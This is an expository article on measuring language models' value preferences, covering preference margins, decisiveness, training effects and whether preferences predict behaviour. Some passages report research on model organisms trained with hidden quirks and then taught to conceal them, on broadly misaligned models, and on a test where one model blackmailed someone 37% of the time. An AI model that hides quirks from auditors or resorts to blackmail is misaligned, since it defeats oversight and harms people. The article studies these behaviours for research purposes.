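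Both models assume that ties are most common between closely matched options, and both use a single tie parameter for all pairs. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that this approach fitted the ties in Chatbot Arena votes poorly, with errors above 10%. Letting the parameter differ between pairs reduced the errors by two orders of magnitude. In a test of values, a parameter that varies by pair could help identify pairs that are hard to compare. If honesty and harm prevention drew many more neutral answers than other pairs with the same margin, closeness alone would not explain the difference.

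Models don't always use neutral options sensibly, however. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models lists of preferences and asked questions that the lists didn't always answer. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognize the unanswerable questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose it for questions that the lists did answer. The preferences belonged to other agents, so the results are only indirect evidence about how models report their own.

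The same study found that incomparable options do not always produce an even split. In questions without a neutral option, all four models had to choose between two bundles of items, neither of which was better item by item. They almost always favoured the bundle with the single best item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. A model that settles hard value conflicts by a similar rule of thumb could show a large margin.

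### Slightly improving one option

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to distinguish equality from incomparability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. According to the argument, then, neither career is better than the other, and they are not equally good.

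Critics reply that one career may be better without our knowing it, or that it may be vague which is better. Ruth Chang argues that the careers stand in a fourth relation, called being "on a par". A test of a model's choices can't settle this dispute, but it can show whether a small improvement to one option leads the model to choose it.

With a language model, the researcher can first measure how often the model chooses an improved option over the original. Suppose the model chooses equally often between the honest and protective options in a dilemma, and chooses an improved honest option over the original one 69% of the time, a margin of 0.8. If the model is indifferent between the original honest option and the protective one, it should also choose the improved honest option over the protective one 69% of the time. If the honest and protective options are hard to compare, that probability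 may stay near 50%.

Mazeika and colleagues describe a similar case. GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, and always answered "A", whichever option came first. It always took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and always took the car when they cut it to $1,000. This supports their view that always answering "A" expresses indifference. But $10,000 is more than triple the original sum, which is not a small improvement. If GPT-4o had kept answering "A" at $3,500, its behaviour would fit a range of sums roughly equal in value to the car better than an exact tie at $3,000.

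A small improvement to one option can also have little effect when the answers come from a mixture of orderings. Suppose the honesty-first and harm-prevention-first orderings each produce half the answers. An improvement worth 0.8 raises the honest option's share from 95% to 98% under one ordering and from 5% to 10% under the other. Its overall share rises only from 50% to 54%. A failed improvement test is therefore evidence against indifference, but it doesn't show that the options are hard to compare.

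The model may also be inconsistent. *Incoherent Values* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and ordered seven versions of each from least to most desirable. One set, shown in MINT Lab's slide summary of the study, runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness a person has ever felt. Models compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each.

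Models picked the better of two rungs on the same ladder 97.3% of the time on average. But against a fixed alternative, the win rate rose or held steady all the way up the ladder in only 59.5% of cases. When GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between the person's happiness and saving an alligator, two of the six improvements made it less likely to choose happiness.

This measure is strict because one small dip counts as a failure. Curves that move in only one direction fitted the win rates well, with an average R² of 0.93. The team ran the trials at temperature 0, so a changed answer in one of the two presentation orders could move the win rate by about 50 percentage points. Testing improvements of several sizes, in several wordings, would make it less likely that one erratic answer decides the result.

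### Measurements that separate the causes

No single measurement identifies all four causes of an even split, but combining the measurements narrows down the possibilities. The table is based on the assumption that any random answering affects all questions equally.

| Cause | Choices between values far apart in the order | The two values against a third | Small improvement to one option | Likely answer when neutrality is allowed |
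|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Nearly unanimous | About equally successful | Has its full effect | "Equal" |
| Random answers | Well short of unanimous | About equally successful | Has a reduced effect, also against the original option | "Cannot decide" or a refusal |
| Opposed orderings | Nearly unanimous if the orderings agree | Can differ widely | Has little effect | A definite choice, but not always the same one |
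| Hard to compare | Usually nearly unanimous | Can differ widely | Has little effect | "It depends", more often than for other pairs with the same margin |

Researchers should also record results separately for the two presentation orders. A model that always answers "A" and a model that answers at random both choose each option about 50% of the time when the orders are pooled, but only the random model does so within each order.

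Opposed orderings and hard comparisons are the most difficult to tell apart. One test is to ask a model about two different dilemmas in the same conversation. If the model keeps the same ordering throughout, the 60–40 mixture would favour honesty in both dilemmas 54% of the time, compared with 35% if the answers were independent. A model may repeat its first choice just for consistency, so a high rate is only weak evidence of a mixture, but a rate near 35% would count against orderings that last a whole conversation. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for independent signs of separate orderings in the models' written reasoning or internal activations.

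## How training changes the size of preference gaps

Researchers who study how training affects preference gaps often average the gaps into one number, called decisiveness. They take the fitted probability $P$ of choosing the first option in each pair and average $|2P-1|$ over all $N$ pairs:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j}\left|2P(i \succ j)-1\right|$$

A pair that the model splits evenly adds 0 to the sum, and a pair in which it always picks the same option adds 1. With a decisiveness of $D$, the model picks its favourite in a randomly chosen pair $(1+D)/2$ of the time on average, so a decisiveness of 0.6 means it picks its favourite 80% of the time.

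For the hypothetical five-value model, the figures are as follows.

| Version | Change from version A | Spearman's rho with A | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1 | 0.72 |
| B | All margins halved | 1 | 0.49 |
| C | Only honesty's utility fell | 1 | 0.65 |
| E | Same five utilities, but most belong to different values | 0.1 | 0.72 |

Decisiveness drops sharply in version B, even though the rank correlation stays at 1. Decisiveness is the same in versions A and E, although their values are in a very different order, because the average doesn't depend on which value has which utility. It also doesn't show which gaps changed. Only honesty changed in version C, which has a decisiveness of 0.65, but shrinking all of A's margins by a fifth would give the same result.

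### Models altered on purpose

AI safety researchers sometimes study a flaw, such as a secret loyalty, by training it into a model, which they call a model organism. In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined whether this training also affects unrelated preferences. The team tested models with a trained character, such as a poetic or loving one, and models from AuditBench, a collection in which each model has a hidden quirk. They also tested models that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrowly harmful data.

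Almost all of the altered models were less decisive than the models they were made from. Among the misaligned models, decisiveness fell at every size, though by less in the weaker models, which were less decisive to begin with. Most of the altered models still did well on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the change.

In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in more detail and tested a way to reduce it. They studied synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers write thousands of documents about an invented reality and train a model on them as if they were ordinary text. For each of four AuditBench quirks, such as a strong concern for animal welfare or a subtle bias towards promoting itself, they used about 40,000 documents describing a fictional AI system,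 PRISM-4, that had the quirk.

Researchers usually train a finished assistant on such documents directly. An assistant starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and converse. Nutter and colleagues instead trained the base model on the documents, recorded how its weights changed, and added that change to the finished assistant's weights, a method they call grafting.

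The study measured preferences with 500 items and 12,500 comparisons per model, about a tenth of all possible pairs. It took the probability of each answer from the model's output instead of sampling answers, so a change in sampling temperature can't explain the results. It then fitted a Thurstonian model with the same variance for every item and calculated decisiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, over all 124,750 pairs.

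| Model | Unmodified | Trained directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

The Qwen and Llama figures for altered models are averages over the four quirks, while the DeepSeek figures come from a single training run with the animal welfare quirk. In the unmodified Llama, the favourite in a randomly chosen pair won 92% of the time on average, compared with 71% after direct training and 87% after grafting.

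Decisiveness roughly halved in both Qwen and Llama, but the margins probably shrank by more than half. Suppose the fitted utilities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, measured in units of the noise in each utility. For any pair, $|2P-1|$ is then the chance that one standard normal draw is smaller in size than $s$ times another. The ratio of two such draws follows a known distribution, which gives

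$$D = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan s$$

By this formula, direct training reduced $s$ by about two thirds in Qwen, from 1.65 to 0.58, and by about four fifths in Llama, from 4.1 to 0.77. With grafting, Llama's margins still shrank by nearly half, but decisiveness fell by only 11.5 points because many of the original margins were so wide that halving them hardly changed the choice probabilities.

Nutter and colleagues also calculated how likely a model is to choose in a circle. Take three items $a$, $b$ and $c$ that are next to each other in the fitted ranking. If the model picks $a$ over $b$ with probability $x$, $b$ over $c$ with probability $y$, and $c$ over $a$ with probability $z$, its three choices form a circle, in one direction or the other, with probability

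$$xyz + (1-x)(1-y)(1-z)$$

In Qwen, the average chance of a cycle over 1,000 such triples was 11.6% before training, 18.0% after direct training and 13.5% after grafting. Shrinking a consistent set of margins also raises this figure, because near-even choices form cycles by chance, so the increase doesn't show that Qwen's underlying preferences became circular. For honesty, harm prevention and privacy, the figure is 17.6% in version A and 22.8% in version B, which has the same order and smaller margins in the same proportions.

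Both statistics describe one model at a time, so neither shows whether the 500 items kept their order. A rank correlation with the original model would show this, but it wouldn't show whether the gaps had narrowed.

The fitted utilities don't correct for a preference for the first or second option either. Nutter and colleagues randomized the order, so a model that began to choose by position more often would look less decisive even if its preferences among the items were just as strong. Some of the measured loss could come from this.

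### Damage or an intended change of character

Some readers of Arcadia Alignment's post questioned whether the models were damaged at all. One argued that a model trained to be poetic or humorous should be expected to follow precise instructions less well, because the training was meant to change its character. This reader was mainly discussing the other benchmarks and accepted that decisiveness "maybe points at something real". But the argument could also apply to decisiveness, since a model trained to flatter people, for example, might have few firm preferences of its own.

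One of AuditBench's developers gave a different explanation for the broken reasoning that Arcadia Alignment had found in some of the Qwen models. The developers had trained those models in a format without reasoning, which probably disrupted their ability to reason. That disruption is unlikely to explain the loss of decisiveness, since Nutter and colleagues found a larger loss in Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason before it answers.

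The best evidence that the loss is mostly a side effect comes from a separate experiment, in which Nutter and colleagues taught Qwen3-14B false facts instead of a new character. Averaged over five false claims, direct training lowered the model's decisiveness from 65.3 to 30.6, while grafting lowered it only to 60.1. The directly trained models also believed the claims more strongly, so the team checked an earlier point in their training, when their belief was about as strong as that of the grafted models (84 versus 82 out of 100). Their decisiveness had already fallen to 33.1. The size of the loss therefore depended on how the researchers instilled the false beliefs, even when the models held them about equally strongly.

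Other side effects were equally unlikely to have been intended. After direct training on the quirk documents, the probability that Qwen3-14B assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%.

Grafting may have preserved more of Llama's preferences partly because it changed the model less. On a test of how strongly Llama displayed its quirk, the directly trained models averaged 74.6 and the grafted models 42.5, compared with 27.2 for the unmodified model.

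AuditBench's second round of training, which teaches the models to hide their quirks, helps to separate these explanations. Nutter and colleagues tried two methods on Llama. The first used both good and bad examples of concealment. Afterward, the two groups displayed their quirks about equally (61.8 for the grafted models and 63.9 for the directly trained ones), but the grafted models were still more decisive, at 60.0 against 48.2. The second method used only good examples and reversed the gap in decisiveness, with the grafted models falling to 44.8 and the directly trained ones rising to 52.6.

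Nutter and colleagues suggest that training a finished assistant on the documents interferes with what it learned in post-training. Their experiments on Olmo-3-32B support this. They trained the animal welfare quirk into the model at several stages and applied each resulting change to the final assistant, which had a decisiveness of 61.3. Applying the change learned before post-training resulted in a decisiveness of 63.4, while applying those learned at later stages lowered it to between 31.9 and 44.2. Interference could explain only part of the reversal in Llama. It could explain why the grafted models lost 28.5 points after a round of training as finished assistants, but not why the directly trained models gained 11 points from the same round.

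A fall in decisiveness can also accompany better behaviour. Nutter and colleagues grafted the effects of training on constitutional documents, which set out how an AI should behave, onto a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, the grafted model's blackmail rate was 1.2%, compared with 37% for the comparison model. Its decisiveness was also lower, at 54 compared with 62. Using decisiveness to measure how firmly a model holds good values would therefore have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

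### Larger gaps in more capable models

Comparisons between ordinary models suggest the opposite. Arcadia Alignment found that decisiveness generally rises with capability, although not steadily among the strongest models. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier reported a similar pattern for hypothetical outcomes. Wang and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds when a model has to do what it chooses. They had 20 models pick one of two questions and answer it, or pick one of two professional tasks and begin work on it.

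Preference strength, measured as the average of $|P-0.5|$ (half of decisiveness), correlated with a general index of capability at 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for tasks. With six other measures, including accuracy on a science benchmark and the model's release date, the correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.84 for questions and from 0.53 to 0.64 for tasks. The trend is therefore unlikely to depend on the choice of index.

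The size of the trend is less certain because each question appeared in only nine comparisons per model, so the fitted margins depend heavily on the penalty that Wang and colleagues used to keep them small. Some of the weaker models also chose mostly by position. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, favoured the first task by odds of about 257 to 1. The fit includes a position term, but answers like these contain little information about the tasks, so the penalty shrinks the margins more. Part of the trend could therefore come from stronger models choosing by position less often.

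Rank correlation measures how similarly two models order their preferences, not how strong those preferences are. Between pairs of models, the median rho was 0.63 for individual questions and 0.46 for individual tasks, which shows moderate agreement about what to prefer. On tasks, strong models tended to agree more with other strong models, and weak models with other weak ones, so the wider gaps in strong models are probably not just larger versions of the gaps in weak ones.

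Wang and colleagues compared different models and included no base models, so they couldn't show that training widens the gaps within one model. Nutter and colleagues came closer. They post-trained Qwen3-14B's base model themselves on 200,000 examples, and the resulting model's decisiveness was only 18, compared with 65.3 for the assistant that Qwen's developers made from the same base. The developers' much longer post-training probably accounts for much of the difference, but their assistant is also far more capable, and this experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of capability.

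The developers of Olmo-3-32B built two assistants from the same checkpoint. The version trained to answer directly had a decisiveness of 61.3, and the version trained to reason first had 33.2. The reasoning version's chat format may have distorted some of the answers, since a different test that also relies on output probabilities gave odd results with that format.

### Following values from one checkpoint to the next

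*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* followed a smaller model, Olmo-3-7B, through five checkpoints. The first was the base model. The second and third followed two stages of supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate example answers), first on reasoning and then on instructions. The fourth followed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the fifth followed reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

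The team used the same 43,960 questions as Tim but grouped the values into 265 broader ones. A second model scored how strongly each of Olmo's answers favoured each of the two values in the question. The value with the higher score won, and a Bradley–Terry model converted the wins into utilities. A narrow win counts as much as a clear one, so the utility margins reflect how often one value beats another across questions, but not how strongly a typical answer favours it.

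The researchers also calculated Spearman's rho between successive stages. The ranking changed most during instruction fine-tuning and DPO, less during the reasoning stage, and least during reinforcement learning. In this case, they could have identified the stages with the largest changes from rank correlation alone, but not which values rose or fell. The utilities show that values related to safety, such as attention to a user's age or past trauma, rose during fine-tuning and fell again during DPO.

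Much of this movement may come from changes in how often a model refuses. For some values, the answers that favour the value most are refusals. Respecting intellectual property, for example, can mean declining to copy something. If a model starts refusing more often, many such values rise together, and their margins over other values widen. The researchers wrote a second test with less dangerous questions and no refusals among the model answers. The changes in values were still correlated with refusal, though less strongly, so the values seem to share something beyond the act of refusing.

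The researchers compared the size of changes using the standard deviation of the changes in utility across all the values. This was larger after more training, and also when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the DPO data, which pushed the model towards refusing. They conclude that making the fine-tuned model safer was easier than undoing the safety it had already learned.

This standard deviation measures movement that a rank correlation can miss. It is 0.88 from version A to B and 0.28 from A to C, although rho is 1 in both cases. It doesn't show whether all the utilities changed scale together or particular values moved, so it is most useful with a list of the values that moved most.

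Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short paper from the same project, predicted the effects of DPO from the training data before training began. They compared the model's internal activations for the preferred and rejected answers and measured how far the difference pointed towards each value. The predicted and actual changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741, so the method is fairly good at predicting which values will gain most relative to the others, but it doesn't predict how large the gains will be. A developer could correctly expect privacy to gain relative to honesty without knowing whether the margin between them would change by 0.1 or by 2.

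Mixed data can also keep the changes small, because examples that push a model in opposite directions can partly cancel out. When the researchers fine-tuned Olmo on only the safer half of a set of real conversations, it became safer than when they used the whole set, despite training on fewer examples. A small change in a margin therefore doesn't mean the data was unrelated to those values.

Bhatia and colleagues recorded the size and timing of changes, which they call drift magnitude and drift time. Their models could support an issue, oppose it or stay neutral. In the immigration case described earlier, comparing only the first and last checkpoints would show the 38-point rise in neutrality but not how early it happened.

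With only three stances to rank and no ties, rho can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. If neutrality was already the most common stance and the other two kept their order, rho would be 1 despite the 38-point rise. If neutrality moved from second place to first, rho would be 0.5, but a two-point rise could have the same effect if the top two stances started close together.

The stance probabilities also have a limitation, because neutrality can rise sharply without changing the margin between support and opposition. Suppose a model supports a policy in 40% of answers, opposes it in 20% and is neutral in the other 40%. If neutrality rises to 78% at the proportional expense of both, support falls to about 15% and opposition to about 7%. The odds between them are still 2 to 1, so the model's preference between the sides is as strong as before, even though it takes a side much less often.

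None of these averages shows how training on one value affects each of the others. *may research note* describes a measure that does. For nine values, the author trained a model to prioritize one value at a time and recorded how often it then prioritized each of the others. If $a(i,j)$ is the rate at which a model trained on value $i$ prioritizes value $j$, and $a(\varnothing,j)$ is the rate before training, the effect is

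$$M(i,j) = \frac{a(i,j)-a(\varnothing,j)}{1-a(\varnothing,j)}$$

The effect is the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. If training on honesty raised the rate for privacy from 40% to 55%, the effect would be 0.25. The scale is lopsided. It can't go above 1, but a fall from 90% to 60% would give an effect of −3. Falls in values the model already favoured strongly can therefore look much larger than equally big rises.

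## Whether larger margins predict behaviour outside the test

In version C of the five-value example, honesty's margin over harm prevention fell from 0.8 to 0.1. A hospital that uses the model in a chatbot would want to know whether it will now tell patients fewer unwelcome truths. The fall matters to the hospital only if margins from short test questions predict what the model does when the same two values conflict elsewhere. A stronger claim is that a large margin shows motivation, so the model will do better work when the work promotes honesty. There is moderate evidence that margins predict other choices between the same values, mostly for large margins. The evidence that they predict effort is much weaker, and the most direct test found no effect.

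### From single questions to conversations

Tim fitted his utilities to single questions. He then checked whether they also predicted how four of the more predictable models behaved in longer conversations. He used Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic in which one AI model, the auditor, talks to the model being tested. The auditor was told to bring two values into conflict, and an automated grader scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the tested model embodied each. The test covered 20 pairs of values, with four conversations per pair.

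In all four models, the value with the higher utility also tended to score higher in conversation. The predictions were weakest for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because its margins were smaller. Tim illustrates this with "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint", the pair on which Grok-4 has a wide margin.

| | Dramatic craft | Narrative restraint | Margin | Predicted share for dramatic craft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
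| Grok-4 | 3.69 (12th) | −3.41 (986th) | 7.10 | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.71 (6th) | −0.02 (568th) | 1.73 | 85% |

Both models rank dramatic craft far above narrative restraint, and GPT-4.1-mini ranks dramatic craft higher than Grok-4 does. But its utility margin between the two is only a quarter of Grok-4's, so GPT-4.1-mini should favour restraint about 15 times in 100, while Grok-4 should hardly ever do so. The margins, unlike the ranks, give a reason to expect GPT-4.1-mini to behave less consistently.

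The samples are small, though. With 20 pairs, even 15 correct predictions for a model would give a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. The evidence linking small margins to weak predictions also comes largely from one model, which may differ from the other three in other ways. The pairs were chosen because the models had strong preferences about them, so the test provides little evidence about margins as narrow as 0.1.

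Tim also compared models with each other, which is closer to comparing two versions of the same model. He checked whether the model with the larger margin for a pair of values also had the larger gap between its conversation scores for those values. This held for some pairs of models but not for others, and more often where the margins differed more. Two versions of the same model will usually differ by less than Grok-4 and GPT-4.1-mini do, so a test of this size could easily miss the effect of a fall in margin from 0.8 to 0.1.

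In a much larger study from the UK AI Security Institute, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of donation recipients from a set of 72. In separate queries, the models advised a user which of two recipients to donate to. The Elo scores from the two sets of choices had a Spearman correlation between 0.94 and 0.98. That is impressively high, but "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are similar questions, and Spearman correlation compares only the order of the scores, not the margins between them.

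A regression on the recipients' scores showed that the same models refused to give advice less often when either recipient had a higher score, with refusals especially common when both scores were low. The margin alone would not have predicted this, because two low-scoring recipients can be as closely matched as two high-scoring ones.

### Differences between models on HarmBench

Chiu and colleagues tested whether value priorities predict behaviour in a different setting. They compared the Elo scores of the 16 LitmusValues in 28 models with published results on HarmBench, which tests whether people can get a model to help with things like cybercrime, biological weapons and misinformation. The dilemmas used to calculate the Elo scores don't cover any of these topics. Models that did better on HarmBench tended to have higher scores for privacy (rho = 0.51), truthfulness (0.43) and respect (0.40),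 and lower scores for sustainability (−0.55), learning (−0.49) and care (−0.48).

The analysis used each value's Elo score within a model rather than its rank. A value's score rises as it wins more of its conflicts, so a model can get a higher score for privacy even if privacy was already in first place. This helped because all the flagship models put privacy first or second, so its rank could barely have distinguished them. But the analysis compared the models using Spearman's rho, which uses only their order, so the results don't show how much safer a model is for each extra Elo point. Chiu and colleagues didn't test whether the gap between two particular values predicts anything.

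Six of the 16 values passed the usual 5% threshold, when chance alone would produce about one. If the threshold is corrected for 16 tests, only sustainability passes. Many of the 28 models come from the same few families, so they amount to fewer than 28 independent cases. Even a solid correlation would not show its cause. A developer that works hard to make its models refuse harmful requests may also train them to protect privacy, in which case raising one model's privacy score might not make it safer.

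### Changes of format

Margins predict behaviour less reliably when the new situation has a different format from the test. Slama and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which models moved from protective values, such as harmlessness, towards personal ones, such as user autonomy, when the conflicts were open-ended instead of multiple-choice. A margin between harmlessness and autonomy from a multiple-choice test could therefore be too large for ordinary conversation, or even have the wrong sign.

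Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found a similar shift between choice tasks and games. They gave three open-weight models 15 sets of questions like those economists use to measure people's concern for others and for the environment. The same models then played three games with a scripted partner. In one game, each token a player contributes to a common pot raises the two players' combined earnings but lowers the contributor's own.

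In the choice tasks, all three models gave their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own. In the games, they gave their partner's earnings almost no weight and the environment less than in the choice tasks. The researchers estimated how consistent each model's choices were separately from its values, so greater randomness in the games is unlikely to explain the difference. When they used the choice tasks to predict the final round of each game, the models consistently earned more for themselves than predicted.

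Utilities fitted to one game still helped to predict choices in the other two, which suggests that the models had something like stable priorities within the games. But the weights could vary a lot between games. When Abels and colleagues told the models to care only about the environment, the environment's estimated weight was 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss but 0.42 in a game about managing a shared resource.

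Tim found another limit when he tried to reduce refusals by appealing to values that models ranked highly. He wrote ten requests that a model might or might not refuse, then reworded them to appeal to high-ranking values for each of four models, such as "academic excellence" for Grok-4. He also had Claude write more requests of the same kind. The rewording did not reduce refusals, except for Grok-4 on the requests Claude had written (p = 0.02), which could be chance given the number of comparisons. Tim suggests that training may instil something like hard rules about refusals, which override the trade-offs the utilities describe.

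### Utilities as incentives

People usually put more effort into outcomes they care about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They first fitted utilities for seven models, following Mazeika and colleagues' method. Each outcome was a political policy or a number of lives saved, specified by religion, nationality or animal species. The fits predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, so the models' preferences were coherent.

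The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers gave the model each task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two texts without knowing which outcome each text was written for. There were 75 comparisons for each combination of model, task and type of outcome, or 8,400 in total.

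The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could produce better or worse work and that the judges would detect the difference.

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first text won, ignoring ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Told to make a maximum effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
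| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A plain instruction to try harder improved the models' work over the baseline in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models were not already doing their best. Promising a high-utility outcome did not improve on the same baseline in any combination. The models were not ignoring the promised outcomes, because they did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, such as research into bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups.

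These averages could hide an effect that appears only when the two outcomes are far apart in utility, so Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the size of the gap mattered. The gaps averaged 2.18 and ranged from 0.31 to 4.23, in the units of a Thurstonian fit rather than log-odds. They ran a logistic regression on the 3,865 pairs in which the judges preferred one text, leaving out ties, and allowed for differences between models, tasks and types of outcome. Each extra unit of utility gap multiplied the odds of a win for the high-utility text by 1.03 (95% interval 0.93 to 1.14, p = 0.59), so there was no clear sign that larger gaps led to better work.

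The interval is still consistent with a moderate effect. Going from the smallest gap to the largest would raise a 50% win rate to about 53% on the best estimate, and to about 63% at the upper end of the interval. When the researchers divided the pairs into ten groups by gap size, the group with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, at 57.3%. *Do LLMs Have Desires*, a post by one of the study's authors, attributes that result entirely to the political policies. The models seemed to do worse work for policies they strongly disliked, but no better work for policies they favoured than when no outcome was specified.

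The gaps may also be a poor measure of how firmly a model holds a preference. Zhou and Ackerman collected the choices at a temperature of zero and asked about each selected pair once in each order, so a weak preference could look the same as a strong one. The fitted gap between two outcomes probably depends more on how many other outcomes lie between them than on how reliably the model prefers one to the other. Repeating the choices at a normal temperature would better measure margins in the sense used here.

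One reader of the post suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. The author replied that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change the models' work, and that their written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. Another reader asked how people behave in the same situation, but the study has no data on this. Someone who would rather save an elephant than a cockroach might not write a better essay for the elephant's sake either. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the strongest models because of the cost, so their result may not hold for those models.

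### Ratings of motivation and accuracy on tasks

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, using a different method. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. In separate sessions, the models chose between pairs of the same tasks. Each extra point of difference between two ratings raised the log-odds of choosing the higher-rated task by at least 0.016, so a 50-point difference would correspond to a margin of 0.8 or more. When a model chose the same task both times it was asked, that task's rating was on average 12 points higher than the other's, but when the model switched, the two ratings did not differ significantly.

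This supports the claim that models choose more consistently when the gaps are larger, at least where the options stay the same. Wang and colleagues' experiments, in which models had to perform the tasks they chose, also concern choices more than effort.

Nahum and colleagues had a language model grade the work. Ratings of motivation correlated with overall performance at 0.33 to 0.41. But the tasks differed, and one of the low-rated ones was to count from 1 to 1 billion. A model will do badly at that however motivated it is, so its low rating may just be a forecast of failure. *Do LLMs Have Desires* makes the same point in reply to a reader who cited the study. When the team held the task constant and told models it was meaningless, their work got worse. But that shows the effect of a discouraging prompt, much like the effort instruction in reverse, rather than of a preference the model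 already had.

Slama and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the questions the same and changing only who would benefit. Five models answered 9,427 yes-or-no reading questions for a user who would donate any winnings to a named recipient. Two were more accurate for recipients they preferred, with rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. In the model with the 0.64 correlation, however, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers. A third model tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, and the remaining two showed no significant relationship.

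On harder tasks involving web searches, programming and hacking challenges, none of the five models did significantly better for its favourite recipients. Those tests compared only each model's five most and five least preferred recipients, with five attempts per task, so they could have missed a small effect.

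## When a narrowing margin precedes a change of order

If honesty leads harm prevention by 0.8 and training lowers honesty gradually, the margin must shrink to zero before the two values change places. Every gradual reordering therefore begins with a narrowing margin. Most narrowing doesn't lead to a reordering, though, because a margin can stop or widen again before it reaches zero. In a list of 16 values, which has 120 pairs, an update that moves the margins at random will narrow about 60 of them, and only the few that were already close to zero can cross it. Predicting a swap every time a margin narrows would therefore almost always be wrong.

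Multiplying every margin by the same positive factor never reverses an order. Even if updates repeatedly halve version A's margins, honesty stays ahead of harm prevention. The smaller margins make a later swap more likely only if later updates continue to shift the utilities of individual values as far as they did before.

### The margin as a random walk

A simple model shows how the chance of a reversal depends on the size of the margin. Suppose each update adds an independent random amount to the margin, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $s$. After $T$ updates, the total change has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{T}$. If the margin starts at $m$, the chance that the order is reversed after the last update is $\Phi(-m/(s\sqrt{T}))$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$.

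The margin may also reach zero earlier and come back. From zero it is equally likely to finish on either side, so the chance of touching zero at any time is twice the chance of finishing below it:

$$P(\text{touching zero within } T \text{ updates}) \approx 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

The table uses an illustrative $s$ of 0.15 and four updates. The last column adds a steady fall of 0.1 per update.

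| Margin now | Touches zero within four updates | Reversed after the fourth | Reversed after the fourth, with a steady fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74% | 37% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 18% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 9% |

The second column assumes that the margin moves continuously. A researcher who tests only the four finished versions would miss some brief reversals, so for a margin of 0.4 the chance of seeing at least one is about 12% instead of 18%.

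The risk rises steeply as the margin falls. Over four updates, a drop from 0.8 to 0.6 barely changes the risk, while a drop from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the chance that the margin touches zero from 18% to 50%. The risk depends on the ratio of $m$ to $s$, so a change of scale common to both can be harmless. In version B, honesty leads by 0.4 instead of 0.8. If $s$ stays at 0.15, the risk rises from under 1% to 18%, but if $s$ halves too, it stays under 1%.

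Raising the sampling temperature shrinks both the margin and the effect of training on it for any single question, because it divides every logit, including any change that training has made to it. If training has instead weakened the model's preferences, the next round of training won't necessarily have a weaker effect, so a change of order may well be more likely. The measured order becomes less reliable in either case, because the error in 400 choices doesn't shrink along with the margins.

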